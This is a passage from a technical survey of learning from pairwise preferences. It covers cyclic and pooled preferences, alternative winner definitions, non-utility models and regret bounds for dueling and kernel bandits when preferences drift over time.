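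Persistent bias affects a fixed share of answers, so C grows with T. Suppose a person would choose picture A over picture B in 55% of careful comparisons, but an irrelevant feature of B, such as a brighter border, switches one in ten of the answers that should have gone to A. A now wins 49.5% of the time, and repeating the comparison will not restore its majority. A linear guarantee is realistic for this evaluator, since any program that relies only on these answers will converge on what the bias favours.

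We also cannot tell from a budget whose answers are wrong. If the evaluator is a group, someone with unusual tastes looks much like an adversary who flips answers. Oh warns practitioners not to filter out legitimate minority feedback as noise. Methods that remove outliers risk doing this, because they discard answers that disagree with the rest. Uncertainty weights do not depend on the answer, but they discount unfamiliar comparisons. If only a minority of users see a certain kind of option, the first answers about it will count for less, even if all are sincere.

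## Preferences that no single utility function can describe

Methods for handling slips and corrupted answers try to recover a utility function obscured by errors, but sometimes no such function exists. Suppose a person comparing three photographs picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 60% of the time. If these are the person's true preference probabilities, no utility function can produce them, but a program that fits one will still output a winner.

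### What a Bradley-Terry fit does with a cycle

Suppose the app asks about all three pairs equally often and collects unlimited answers. At the best Bradley-Terry fit, the win rates that the model predicts for each option add up to the same total as its true win rates:

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\mu\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b)\big)=\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b)$$

where û is the fitted utility. The totals on the right are 1.0 for A, 1.3 for B and 0.7 for C. Fitted utilities of 0, 0.42 and −0.42 reproduce them, so B comes first.

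Dividing each total by two gives the *Borda score*, an option's average probability of beating the other options. The scores are 0.50 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.35 for C. The fit ranks the options in the same order because the left side of the equation rises with û(a), so a larger total requires a higher fitted utility. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the two rankings always agree, even with a regulariser, if the program draws pairs uniformly at random, has unlimited data and can give each option any score.

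The agreement disappears when the program leaves out a pair.

| | True probability | Fit to all pairs | B–C never asked | A–C never asked | A–B never asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 7% |
| B over C | 90% | 70% | 31% | 90% | 90% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% | 60% | 7% | 60% |
| Ranked first | – | B | C | A | B |

When the model is fitted to all three pairs, it is off by 20 percentage points on each and predicts the wrong winner for two of them. When it is fitted to only two pairs, it matches those answers perfectly but is badly wrong about the third. Any of the three photographs can rank first, depending on which pair the app leaves out.

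Asking about some pairs less often than others can change the winner by itself. If the app asks about the pair A and C less than a quarter as often as about each of the other pairs, A overtakes B. If it instead asks about B and C that rarely, C comes first.

Optimisers compare some options more often than others by design. Suppose the app always shows its current favourite against one of the other two photographs, alternating between them, and fits all the answers so far. While A leads, the app never compares B with C, and C eventually overtakes A. While C leads, the app never compares A with B, and that omission favours B. While B leads, it never compares A with C, and that omission favours A. No photograph can keep the lead permanently, however many answers the app collects.

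MR-LPF would select B, and the result would wrongly appear certain. It chooses pairs by uncertainty alone, so with three unrelated options it queries all of them almost equally often. It deletes A once the margin of error falls below about 10 percentage points, even though A beats B in 60% of their comparisons.

B is still a defensible choice, since every photograph here loses to some other one at least 60% of the time. Choosing C is not defensible, because it loses to B 90% of the time. The most harmful result therefore comes from fitting a utility function to a poor selection of questions.

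### Other definitions of the best option

The cycle has no Condorcet winner, so regret against a Condorcet winner is undefined. Researchers have proposed targets that exist for every table of preferences. The *Copeland winner* is the option that beats the largest number of others, and the *Borda winner* has the highest Borda score. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, propose the *von Neumann winner*, a lottery over the options that wins at least half of the time against every single option. With w(a) as the probability of showing option a, the condition is

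$$\sum_a w(a)\,P(a\succ b)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\quad\text{for every option }b$$

where an option beats itself with probability one half. Von Neumann's theorem on two-player games guarantees that such a lottery exists.

In the photograph example, the lottery shows A two-thirds of the time and B and C one-sixth each. Against B, it wins 2/3 × 60% + 1/6 × 50% + 1/6 × 10% = 50% of the time. The lottery favours A, although B has the highest Borda score. B's easy win over C raises its Borda score, but a small share of B in the lottery is enough to offset C's advantage over A. A lottery suits a music service that makes many recommendations, but it is awkward for someone who wants one finished photograph.

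| Target | When it exists | Result in the example | Order of cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | Only if one option beats or ties with every other | None | K log T with fixed gaps, √(KT) in general |
| Copeland winner | Always, though several may tie | A, B and C tie | K² + K log T |
| Borda winner | Always, though several may tie | B | K^(1/3)T^(2/3) |
| Von Neumann winner | Always, as a lottery | A 2/3, B 1/6, C 1/6 | √(KT log K) |

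Each rate measures regret against a different target, so a smaller rate does not mean a better recommendation.

The Condorcet rates show that a learner can do without a utility function and lose little performance if one option beats all the others. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, consider a stronger condition under which the options have a consistent order. For any three options, the margin between the top and bottom must be at least as large as either of the other two margins, and no larger than their sum. When preferences are fixed, the best possible worst-case rate is √(KT) both under this condition and with only a Condorcet winner.

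For Copeland winners, Busa-Fekete and colleagues report the K² + K log T bound and another of order K log K log T, which is better when there are many options. The bounds require that no two options be evenly matched. Copeland scores count wins regardless of margin, so a change from 51% to 49% on one pair can change the winner. Detecting such a small margin takes thousands of comparisons.

Borda scores vary smoothly with the probabilities, but learning them incurs more regret. To estimate the scores, a learner can compare options with random opponents for N comparisons, then commit to the option with the highest estimate. Exploration adds regret of order N, and errors in the estimates add about T√(K/N). The total is smallest when N is of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3), which gives the rate in the table. Saha, Koren and Mansour proved in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (2021) that no algorithm has a better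 worst-case rate. Because results against poor options count towards a Borda score, the learner can't stop showing those options, as it could if it were looking for a Condorcet winner.

Dudík and colleagues approach the von Neumann winner by running two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other. Each copy picks one of the two options, and the evaluator's choice gives +1 to one copy and −1 to the other. The algorithm's guarantee holds against any opponent, so over a long run no fixed option would have done much better than the options the copies picked. But the constants in the guarantee are large, so with three options and 10,000 comparisons, it still allows some option to beat the learner's choices more than 70% of the time.

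Duplicates also affect the targets differently. Adding one copy of B to the photographs makes A the only Copeland winner, because A then beats two options. Adding a copy of C instead makes B the only winner. With four extra copies of B, A has the highest Borda score (0.57 against 0.55 for B), so a Bradley-Terry fit to all pairs would also rank A first. The von Neumann lottery divides B's one-sixth probability among the copies. Dudík and colleagues consider this a major advantage, because a large collection of possible policies may contain many that behave identically.

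They also give a table of five options in which the fourth is both the Copeland and the Borda winner, but the lottery never picks it. Such conflicts seem to be rare. In simulations with web-search ranking functions, the lottery included at least one Copeland winner in more than 99.9% of cases. It never included more than five options in over a million tables, and usually included only one or three.

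### Consistent people who disagree with one another

A cycle can appear even if every evaluator has a consistent ranking. Suppose 40% of an app's users rank the photographs A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. When the app pools their answers, A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. B has the highest Borda score, although most users prefer A to B.

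Pooling can produce only limited inconsistency. The inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues used for one person who switches between rankings also holds for a group, so the probabilities of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" cannot add up to more than 2. The Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to drawing a ranking at random, so the limit also covers evaluators whose noise follows that model. In the original example the sum is 2.1, which disagreement between evaluators could not explain if the same mix of people had answered every question. The evaluators would have to judge different pairs by different criteria, as when a detail in one picture matters only when that picture is compared with certain others.

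Siththaranjan and colleagues treat the identity of the evaluator as *hidden context*, information that affects the answers but is missing from the model's input. Hidden context can also be the day of the week, or which of two sets of instructions an annotator received. The model has to combine these judgements into one score per option, and under the conditions of their theorem it ranks options by Borda score.

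This can mislead a program even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 60% of evaluators rank the options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other options, so it is the Condorcet winner. But B always beats C, so B has a Borda score of 0.70 compared with 0.60 for A, and the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first.

The majority could correct this if they all falsely claimed to prefer C to B. B's score would then fall to 0.40, C's would rise to 0.50 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who know how a program pools answers may therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

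Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on customer feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that information about the grant has a utility of 10 for the 20% of customers with low incomes and 0 for the rest, while other content has a utility of 1 for high-income customers and 0 for the others. The grant information has the higher average utility, 2 against 0.8, but the fitted model ranks the other content higher because 80% of customers prefer it.

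This happens because a Borda score averages percentiles. An option's percentile is the share of other options it beats for a given person or context, regardless of the margin. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. The Borda order does match the order of average utilities if the hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every option.

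They propose estimating a distribution of utilities for each option and treating a wide distribution as a sign that hidden context matters. One version uses normal distributions, which leads to the formula Sinaga and colleagues use for options that are hard to judge, but with the mean replacing the utility. A large variance can therefore reflect either disagreement or difficulty. This version also cannot represent a cycle, because the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

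Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on chatbot comparisons that annotators had made under two sets of instructions, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, a standard model trained on all the comparisons preferred the harmful reply to a safe one 25% of the time. A version that estimated a distribution over fixed utility levels did so 32% of the time when it ranked replies by average utility, but 13% of the time when it ranked them by the first percentile, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The improvement came from penalising replies that annotators judged differently under the two instructions. The same rule could also penalise the grant information, since it is very valuable to some people and useless to most.

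### Models without a utility function

A more direct approach is to model each pair without assuming that its preference comes from a difference in utility. The model needs a function g(x, x′) that changes sign when the options swap places, so that the two choice probabilities add up to one. Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2020), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, build such a model from the kernel

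$$k_G\big((a,b),(c,d)\big)=k(a,c)\,k(b,d)-k(a,d)\,k(b,c)$$

and prove that it can approximate any continuous, bounded function of this kind that fades to zero at infinity, if the ordinary kernel k is flexible enough. Cycles are therefore possible.

The drawback of the new kernel is that each answer gives less information about other pairs. If options A, B and C are unrelated, strong preferences for A over B and B over C raise the predicted chance that A beats C under the dueling kernel, but do not change it under the new one. The new kernel still shares information between similar options, but less of it. On the warmth slider, the correlation between the comparisons "0.8 against 0.2" and "0.8 against 0.5" is 0.61 under the dueling kernel and 0.34 under the new one.

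In simulations by Chau and colleagues, the utility-based Gaussian process became much less accurate as they added more conflicting criteria, while the new model lost little accuracy. With a single ranking and few comparisons, the utility-based model performed better. They also tested both models on four real datasets, along with a logistic regression on the features of the two items. They trained the regression on each pair in both orders, which forces the weights on the two items to be equal and opposite. The regression is therefore also a utility model, whose utility is a weighted sum of features.

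| Data | No utility function | Gaussian process utility | Linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon contests | 78% | 51% | 71% |
| Flat lizard contests | 83% | 80% | 77% |
| American football | 59% | 51% | 65% |
| Citations between papers | 74% | 66% | 62% |

The figures are accuracies on pairs left out of training. Chau and colleagues take the gap between the first two columns as evidence that inconsistent preferences are common. But a simple utility model closes most of the gap for chameleons and is the most accurate for football, so much of the gap probably reflects how well each model used the features. The advantage on citations is clearer, but papers tend to cite others on the same topic, and that tendency does not require cyclic preferences. None of the datasets records a person choosing the option they like best.

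Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, analyse a more structured model for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the use of human judgements to train a language model. If φ(x) lists the d known features of option x, then

$$P(x\succ x')=\mu\big(\phi(x)^{\top}\Theta\,\phi(x')\big),\qquad \Theta^{\top}=-\Theta$$

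The unknown matrix Θ describes how the features of one option interact with those of the other. A utility model is a special case. If the features are f(x) and the constant 1, and Θ has 1 and −1 off the diagonal, the expression inside μ is f(x) − f(x′). With the same Θ, three options whose features are evenly spaced points on a circle form a perfect cycle. A matrix of rank 2, the lowest nonzero rank possible, can therefore describe both a utility and a cycle. With ten features, Θ has 45 free parameters, or 17 if its rank is 2, whereas a linear utility has ten.

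Lee and colleagues aim for a version of the von Neumann winner with a penalty that keeps the policy from becoming too extreme or moving too far from a reference model. Their regret measures how far the learner's policy falls short of an even result against its toughest opponent, after allowing for the penalty. In each round, their greedy algorithm draws one option from the best lottery under its current estimate and the other from an exploration policy. The regret bound is the smaller of

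$$\frac{\eta\,d^4(\log T)^2}{C_{\min}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d^2\sqrt T}{\sqrt{C_{\min}}}$$

leaving out constants and, in the second expression, logarithms. A larger η means a weaker penalty, and C_min measures how well the exploration policy covers the least-tested direction among the features.

The bound assumes that the learner has an exploration policy with C_min above zero. Lee and colleagues argue that this is plausible because developers already collect varied replies by using several models or adding more randomness. The regret includes only the option from the lottery, even though the evaluator also sees the exploratory one, so the result is not comparable with the rates in the earlier table.

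It also requires a lot of data. With ten features, C_min is at most 1/10. Without the penalty, regret cannot exceed T/2, and the bound falls below T/2 only after about 400,000 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Are cycles noise or structure?

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) raises the question of why we do not always use a model that allows cycles, since we do not know whether a person's preferences are transitive. For an individual evaluator, one good reason is that experiments on human intransitivity give little evidence of strong, stable cycles, and a change of taste during a session can look like one. Another is the amount of data needed. By Hoeffding's inequality, confirming a preference of 60% takes about 150 comparisons, so a 20-comparison exoskeleton search could not detect the photograph cycle, and it would learn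 less from each answer if it used the more flexible model.

Weak cycles also do little harm. Even if the apparent cycle in Yasuda and Toda's singing test was real, each of its three sources would lose to another only slightly more than half the time.

There is more reason to treat cycles as structure rather than noise when a program pools many people or compares many options. A group can produce substantial cycles even when each person's ranking is consistent, because the rankings differ between people. Dudík and colleagues found that Condorcet winners quickly became rare as they added search-ranking functions, although they simulated the users' clicks. People who judge replies by several criteria may also produce cycles.

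Ranking a short list without a utility function can require very few extra comparisons. Busa-Fekete and colleagues report that assuming a Bradley-Terry model reduces the number of comparisons needed to rank options by Borda score by at most a logarithmic factor. A program with a few dozen options and thousands of pooled answers can therefore estimate Borda scores directly, using random opponents so that the winner does not depend on which pairs the program chooses to compare. A search over ten billion photo settings cannot do this and has to assume something about how preferences for different pairs are related.

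## Preferences that change during the search

Models that allow cycles don't require a utility function, but their preference probabilities are still fixed. Suppose a person picks the warm version of a photograph over the cool one 70% of the time for 10,000 comparisons, then starts picking the cool one 70% of the time. A program designed for fixed preferences can take a long time to detect the change, because by then it has almost stopped showing the cool version.

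### Why a confident program reacts slowly

In the first t rounds, an efficient dueling bandit compares an option that wins 30% of the time with its rival about (log t)/0.082 times, which is 84 times in 1,000 rounds and 112 in 10,000. Each further comparison requires t to grow by about 8.6%, so after round 10,000 the next test of the cool version is about 860 rounds away. Until then the learner mostly compares the warm version with itself, which gives no information about the cool one. If the cool version wins its test, the learner will test it again sooner, but the wait for that first test grows in proportion to how long the old preference lasted.

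Old answers also slow the recovery. The cool version won about 34 of its first 112 comparisons. At its new winning rate of 70%, it needs another 112 comparisons before its overall share of wins reaches one half.

Kernel methods have a similar problem, because their uncertainty σ keeps shrinking even when new answers contradict old ones, and MR-LPF never returns to an option it has deleted.

To track changing preferences, a program has to keep testing options that look bad, discount old answers, or do both. Either precaution wastes answers if the person's preferences are stable.

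### How much have the preferences changed?

No program can follow preferences that change arbitrarily in every round, so guarantees on dynamic regret depend on a measure of change. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, use two. The number of *switches* counts the rounds in which any preference probability changes. The *total variation* adds up the sizes of the changes:

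$$V=\sum_{t=2}^{T}\max_{a,b}\big|P_t(a\succ b)-P_{t-1}(a\succ b)\big|$$

Both measures include changes that do not affect which option is best. *ANACONDA* therefore proposes counting how often the Condorcet winner changes, or adding up only the changes in the current winner's probabilities.

It also adapts a stricter measure, *significant shifts*, from work on bandits with numerical rewards. Write m_t(a, b) = P_t(a ≻ b) − 1/2 for the margin by which a beats b in round t, and a*_t for the Condorcet winner in that round. Option a has significant regret between rounds s₁ and s₂ if

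$$\sum_{t=s_1}^{s_2} m_t(a^*_t,a)\;\ge\;\sqrt{K\,(s_2-s_1)}$$

A significant shift occurs once every option has had significant regret at some point since the last such shift. Until then, at least one option is *safe*, meaning that a learner could have shown it throughout without significant regret.

The table compares the measures over 1,000 rounds. In the first case, which comes from *ANACONDA*, the warm version has a constant 55% chance of beating each of the other two, while neutral and cool take turns beating each other with certainty. In the second case, the person's utilities for warm, neutral and cool move steadily from 2, 1 and 0 to 0, 1 and 2 over twenty rounds in the middle of the session.

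| Measure | Warm stays best, the others alternate | Taste moves from warm to cool |
|---|---|---|
| Switches | 999 | 20 |
| Total variation | 999 | 0.76 |
| Changes of winner | 0 | 1 |
| Variation in the winner's probabilities | 0 | 0.76 |
| Significant shifts | 0 | 1 |

The second case counts as a significant shift because both tastes last long enough for each version to build up significant regret under one of them. Under the old taste, this takes about 57 rounds for the neutral version and fewer for the cool version. Under the new taste, it takes about 21 rounds for the warm version. If the person returned to the old taste after ten rounds, the winner would have changed twice, but there would be no significant shift.

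### Guarantees for a short list

Saha and Gupta's algorithm, DEX3.S, uses two copies of a bandit algorithm that each choose one of the two options, much like Dudík and colleagues' method for the von Neumann winner. Each copy gives option k a weight W(k) and usually picks options in proportion to their weights. After every answer it updates them by

$$W_{t+1}(k)=W_t(k)\,e^{\eta\,\hat g_t(k)}+\frac{e}{T}\sum_j W_t(j)$$

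where ĝ_t(k) estimates how well option k would have done in that round and η sets how quickly the weights respond. The second term gives every option a small share of the total weight, so an option that has lost for a long time can catch up quickly if it starts to win. The copies also pick an option uniformly at random in a fixed fraction of rounds. With ten options, five stable phases and 1,000 rounds, the theorem sets this fraction at 45%, which is a high price for staying alert.

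Saha and Gupta prove a regret bound of order √(SKT), ignoring logarithms, if the algorithm knows in advance the number of phases S, which is one more than the number of shifts. Without this knowledge, their bound rises to S√(KT). The table shows both bounds for ten options and 1,000 rounds, leaving out constants and treating shifts and phases as the same.

| Shifts | Bound if the number is known | Bound if it is unknown |
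|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 200 | 400 |
| 25 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The first bound stops being useful at 25 shifts, because regret measured in probabilities can never exceed one half per round. At 100 shifts the bound equals T.

For gradual change, Saha and Gupta prove a bound of order V^(1/3)K^(1/3)T^(2/3) for an algorithm that must know V. With K = 10 and T = 1,000, this is about 215 when V = 1 and 500 when V = 12.5. Their lower bounds match both rates, so no algorithm can improve on them in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

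For the person whose taste moves from warm to cool over twenty rounds, the bound is about 250 if S counts every change in the probabilities, 130 if the bound uses total variation, and 77 if S counts only phases with a different winner. The last count is valid because Saha and Gupta's theorem holds for any sequence of benchmark options with S phases, including the sequence of winners. But the program would need the number of changes in the winner, here one, as an input before the search starts.

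*ANACONDA*'s main contribution is to remove the need to know S^CW, the number of times the winner changes. Its regret is of order √(S^CW T), ignoring logarithms and the dependence on K.

The algorithm keeps a list of good options and compares random pairs from it. It removes an option when another option has clearly beaten it over any stretch of rounds since the current episode began. At random times, the algorithm starts a *replay*, which temporarily brings back all the options. If a replay shows that an option on the list has become bad, the algorithm removes it. Once the list is empty, the algorithm starts a new episode with every option restored.

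Replays vary in length because small changes take longer to detect. They cannot be too frequent, because they add regret by showing bad options again.

The theorem's settings are too cautious for short runs. To remove an option, the estimated margins against it must add up to more than C log(T) K√n over n rounds, when n is at least K². With K = 3 options and a run of T = 1,000 rounds, an option that always lost to the best one would need about 1,700 rounds to reach that threshold, even if C were 1.

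In simulations by Saha and Gupta with ten options and ten phases, DEX3.S did only slightly better in long runs than the same algorithm without the extra term in its weights that accounts for changing preferences. This raises doubts about how much adapting to change helps in practice. However, the simulated changes were small, with a standard deviation of five percentage points in each probability, so the best option may not have changed often.

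These results compare the learner with a single best option in each phase. For preferences without a Condorcet winner, Saha and Gupta give a version based on Borda scores. Its bound is weaker, growing like T^(5/6) instead of √T when the numbers of options and phases are fixed, and the algorithm again requires S as an input.

### A safe option that comparisons cannot reveal

A regret bound that depended only on the number of significant shifts would be better still, because brief or harmless changes would not increase it. For bandits with numerical rewards, algorithms can achieve this without knowing the number in advance. Suk and Agarwal prove that no algorithm can do so for dueling bandits if the only assumption is that each round has a Condorcet winner.

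The proof uses three options and two tables of preferences. Before each round, a fair coin flip determines which table applies, and the learner never sees the result.

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm over neutral | 50.1% | 49.9% | 50% |
| Neutral over cool | 50.1% | 49.9% | 50% |
| Warm over cool | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Warm is the winner after heads and cool is the winner after tails. Neutral is never the winner, but it loses to the winner by only 0.1 percentage points. Over 1,000 rounds, always showing neutral gives a regret of 1, which is far too little for any shift to count as significant. Always showing warm gives a regret of about 250, because warm loses by the maximum margin in half the rounds.

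A good learner should therefore settle on neutral. But whichever pair it shows, the answer looks like a fair coin toss, so the learner cannot find out which option is safe, however many answers it collects.

Now imagine a second person for whom warm and neutral have swapped roles, so that warm is safe. The answers again look like fair coin tosses, so the learner behaves in the same way with both people. At least one of the two safe options must make up no more than half of what it shows. With the person for whom that option is safe, at least half of the learner's picks are unsafe and each has an average regret of 1/4. The total regret is therefore at least

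$$T\times\frac12\times\frac14=\frac{T}{8}$$

This does not contradict Saha and Gupta's bounds, because the preferences in the example change in about half of all rounds, and at that rate √(SKT) is larger than T.

The example depends on an odd pattern of preferences. Neutral is almost tied with both warm and cool, yet one of those two always beats the other. The Bradley-Terry model rules this out, and so does the weaker requirement of a consistent order that Suk and Agarwal use. That requirement has two parts. Suppose that i ranks above j and j above k in a given round.

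*Strong stochastic transitivity* sets a lower limit on the margin between the top and bottom options:

$$m(i,k)\ge\max\{m(i,j),\,m(j,k)\}$$

The *stochastic triangle inequality* sets an upper limit:

$$m(i,k)\le m(i,j)+m(j,k)$$

For utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the Bradley-Terry margins are 0.23 for each neighbouring pair and 0.38 for the top and bottom, so strong stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality both hold. In the heads table, the margins are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.5, so only strong stochastic transitivity holds. Suk and Agarwal give a second example where only the triangle inequality holds, so neither condition is enough on its own.

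When both hold, a safe option can be identified from the answers. The first condition means that an option close to the winner cannot lose to any other by a large margin. The second means that it must beat, by a large margin, any option far behind the winner. The safe option therefore beats the unsafe ones on average over many rounds, even if the order keeps changing.

Suk and Agarwal use this structure to obtain a regret bound of order √(K(L̃+1)T) without knowing L̃, the number of significant shifts. Earlier work under the same conditions compared all pairs equally often, and its bound was larger by a factor of √K. Their algorithm uses cumulative regret to choose promising opponents. It doesn't need to rank the options, which would be difficult because the ranking may change in every round.

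The full bound also contains log³ T and a constant. With three options, one significant shift and the constant set to 1, the bound falls below the maximum possible regret only after about 2.5 billion rounds. For human evaluators, the theorem is more useful for understanding which changes in preference are detectable from comparisons than for guaranteeing performance.

### How long should a program remember?

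A simpler way to handle change is to limit how long answers count. A *restart* discards all answers at regular intervals. A *sliding window* keeps only the latest n answers. *Gradual forgetting* gives each answer less weight as it ages.

Choosing the length of the memory is difficult. Suppose a program estimates one preference probability from the last n answers, and the probability moves in one direction by v per answer. If the probability is near one half, the typical random error is about 1/(2√n). The answers are on average n/2 rounds old, so the estimate lags behind the current probability by about vn/2. The table shows both errors, in percentage points, for v = 0.001.

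| Answers kept | Random error | Lag | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 0.5 | 16.3 |
| 63 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 9.4 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 25.0 | 27.2 |

The sum is smallest when n = (1/(2v))^(2/3), which is 63 answers here. If the preference changes ten times as fast, the best window shrinks to about 14 answers and the error rises to about 20 percentage points. No window length removes the error, because lengthening the window to reduce the randomness also increases the lag.

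This calculation also explains the exponents in Saha and Gupta's bound for gradual change. With the best window, the error per round is proportional to v^(1/3). If the total variation over T rounds is V, the average change per round is v = V/T, so the errors add up to about T(V/T)^(1/3) = V^(1/3)T^(2/3).

In short sessions, it may be best to keep every answer. Under the window formula, a search of 20 comparisons, such as Liu and colleagues' exoskeleton searches, should use all the answers unless the preference moves by more than about 0.6 percentage points per comparison, or 11 points over the session. The formula covers only a single pair, but pooling answers across similar pairs does not change the basic trade-off.

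Restarts, windows and gradual forgetting all discard answers by age alone, which wastes information when only some preferences have changed. Selective forgetting, which tries to keep the answers that still hold, is covered in the section on training reward models. A program could also wait for evidence of change before discarding anything, using the tests for drift described in the section on finding the fault.

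### Drift over a continuous range of options

For kernel methods, Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, model drift as a gradual replacement of the utility function:

$$f_{t+1}(x)=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\,f_t(x)+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,g_{t+1}(x)$$

Each g is drawn independently from the same Gaussian process as the original f, and ε is the drift rate. The utility never changes when ε = 0 and is unrelated from one round to the next when ε = 1. The correlation between the utilities in rounds i and j is (1 − ε)^(|i−j|/2). With ε = 0.01, it falls to 0.90 after 20 rounds and 0.61 after 100.

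Bogunovic and colleagues start from GP-UCB, a standard algorithm for numerical scores. It shows the option with the highest value of μ(x) + √β σ(x), where μ is the predicted utility, σ is the uncertainty and β controls how much the program explores. They give two versions for changing utilities. R-GP-UCB restarts after every N rounds. TV-GP-UCB multiplies the kernel by the correlation over time, so old scores have less influence on the estimate.

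Gradual forgetting solves misplaced confidence. Suppose the prior uncertainty about an option is 1, the noise in a score has a variance of 0.01, and the program has scored the option once. The ordinary model's uncertainty then stays at 0.10 for the rest of the search. With gradual forgetting at ε = 0.01, the uncertainty rises to 0.32 after 10 rounds and 0.80 after 100, so the program will eventually test the option again.

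Bogunovic and colleagues prove that, under this model, every algorithm has cumulative regret of at least order εT, even if it sees the whole utility function after each round. The aim is therefore to keep the average regret small when the drift is slow. In long runs with the squared exponential kernel, their upper bounds on average regret are of order ε^(1/8) with restarts and ε^(1/6) with gradual forgetting.

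*Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (Mandl and Kekkonen, August 2026) improved the bound for gradual forgetting to ε^(1/4). The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Bound on average regret | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 | Reduction in ε that halves the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts, ε^(1/8) | 0.56 | 0.32 | 256 times |
| Gradual forgetting, ε^(1/6) | 0.46 | 0.22 | 64 times |
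| Gradual forgetting, ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 | 16 times |
| Lower bound, ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 2 times |

The improvement comes from a tighter limit on how much information T observations can provide about a changing function. The proof divides the run into blocks in which the utility stays roughly the same. The most useful block length is of order ε^(−1/2), or about 10 rounds for ε = 0.01 and 100 for ε = 0.0001. The gap to the lower bound remains large.

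Mandl and Kekkonen also show that β can stay constant. Earlier proofs used a β that grew over time so that the confidence intervals would hold in every round at once. With forgetting, the program cannot become permanently overconfident about an option, so the proof can treat each round separately. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the best constant β was 2.1 for ε = 0.1, 4.3 for ε = 0.01 and 6.4 for ε = 0.001. A larger β works better when drift is slower because what the program learns stays useful for longer.

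The relevant drift is the change in utility between one answer and the next. If a utility drifts at a rate of 0.01 per minute and an office worker needs ten minutes to judge a new room temperature, Mandl and Kekkonen's formula gives an effective rate of 1 − 0.99^10, or about 0.1 per answer. Slow comparisons therefore reduce the number of past answers that remain useful, even when taste changes slowly.

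Both papers prove their guarantees for a program that is given the true ε. Bogunovic and colleagues tested wrong values over 200 rounds, with a true rate of 0.01. Overestimating the drift increased regret slowly. A slight underestimate did little harm, but larger ones increased regret quickly, and assuming no drift was the worst choice they tried. With restarts, overestimating was the greater danger, because restarting too often left too little data in each block. Long blocks gave similar average regret but less predictable results.

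Another test used temperatures from 46 sensors in an office, and the task was to pick the warmest sensor every ten minutes. GP-UCB performed well at first but ended up barely better than random choice. Restarts did better, and gradual forgetting did better still. In a shorter task with 84 traffic readings a day, gradual forgetting beat GP-UCB on most days, but the two were about equal on days when the best sensors hardly changed. Ignoring drift is less harmful in short runs because fewer answers have time to become outdated.

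### A budget for change in kernel methods

A second line of work allows utilities to change in any pattern, sudden or gradual, rather than assuming steady random drift. The total change, defined as the sum over rounds of the largest change in any option's utility, must stay within a variation budget V.

In *Lower Bounds for Time-Varying Kernelized Bandits*, Cai and Scarlett (2025) proved the first lower bounds in this setting, alongside independent work by Iwazaki and Takeno. Cai and Scarlett compare their results with earlier upper bounds. Algorithms based on sliding windows or discounting had a rate that may exceed T even for a fixed V, and they required V as an input, measured more strictly through the kernel norm. In 2023 Hong and colleagues proved a much better rate for an algorithm that does not need V.

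The table applies these rates to the photo app with a Matérn kernel (ν = 2.5) and a fixed budget.

| Result | Order of regret | One slider | Ten sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows and discounting | Γ(T)^(7/8) V^(1/4) T^(3/4) | T^0.90 | T^1.33 |
| Hong and colleagues | Γ(T)^(1/3) V^(1/3) T^(2/3) | T^0.72 | T^0.89 |
| Lower bound | V^(ν/(3ν+d)) T^((2ν+d)/(3ν+d)) | T^0.71 | T^0.86 |

Iwazaki and Takeno's algorithm, R-PERP (restarting phased elimination with random permutation), matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It combines restarts with phases that eliminate weak options, and it shuffles the queries within each phase. Shuffling prevents a gradual change in preferences from coinciding with the queries about particular options and making those options look better or worse than they are.

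With fixed preferences, the best possible exponents are 0.58 for one slider and 0.83 for ten. Allowing preferences to change within the budget raises them to 0.71 and 0.86. Change therefore adds relatively little to the difficulty of searching ten rough dimensions, mainly because that search is already slow. Whether limiting change through the kernel norm makes the problem easier is still unknown, because Cai and Scarlett found a larger gap between the upper and lower bounds in that case.

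### Do these results cover comparisons?

All of these kernel results assume that each query returns a number, the utility plus Gaussian noise, so none of them covers an evaluator who only says which of two options is better.

The model itself would be easy to adapt by multiplying the dueling kernel by the same correlation over time, so that older comparisons would count for less.

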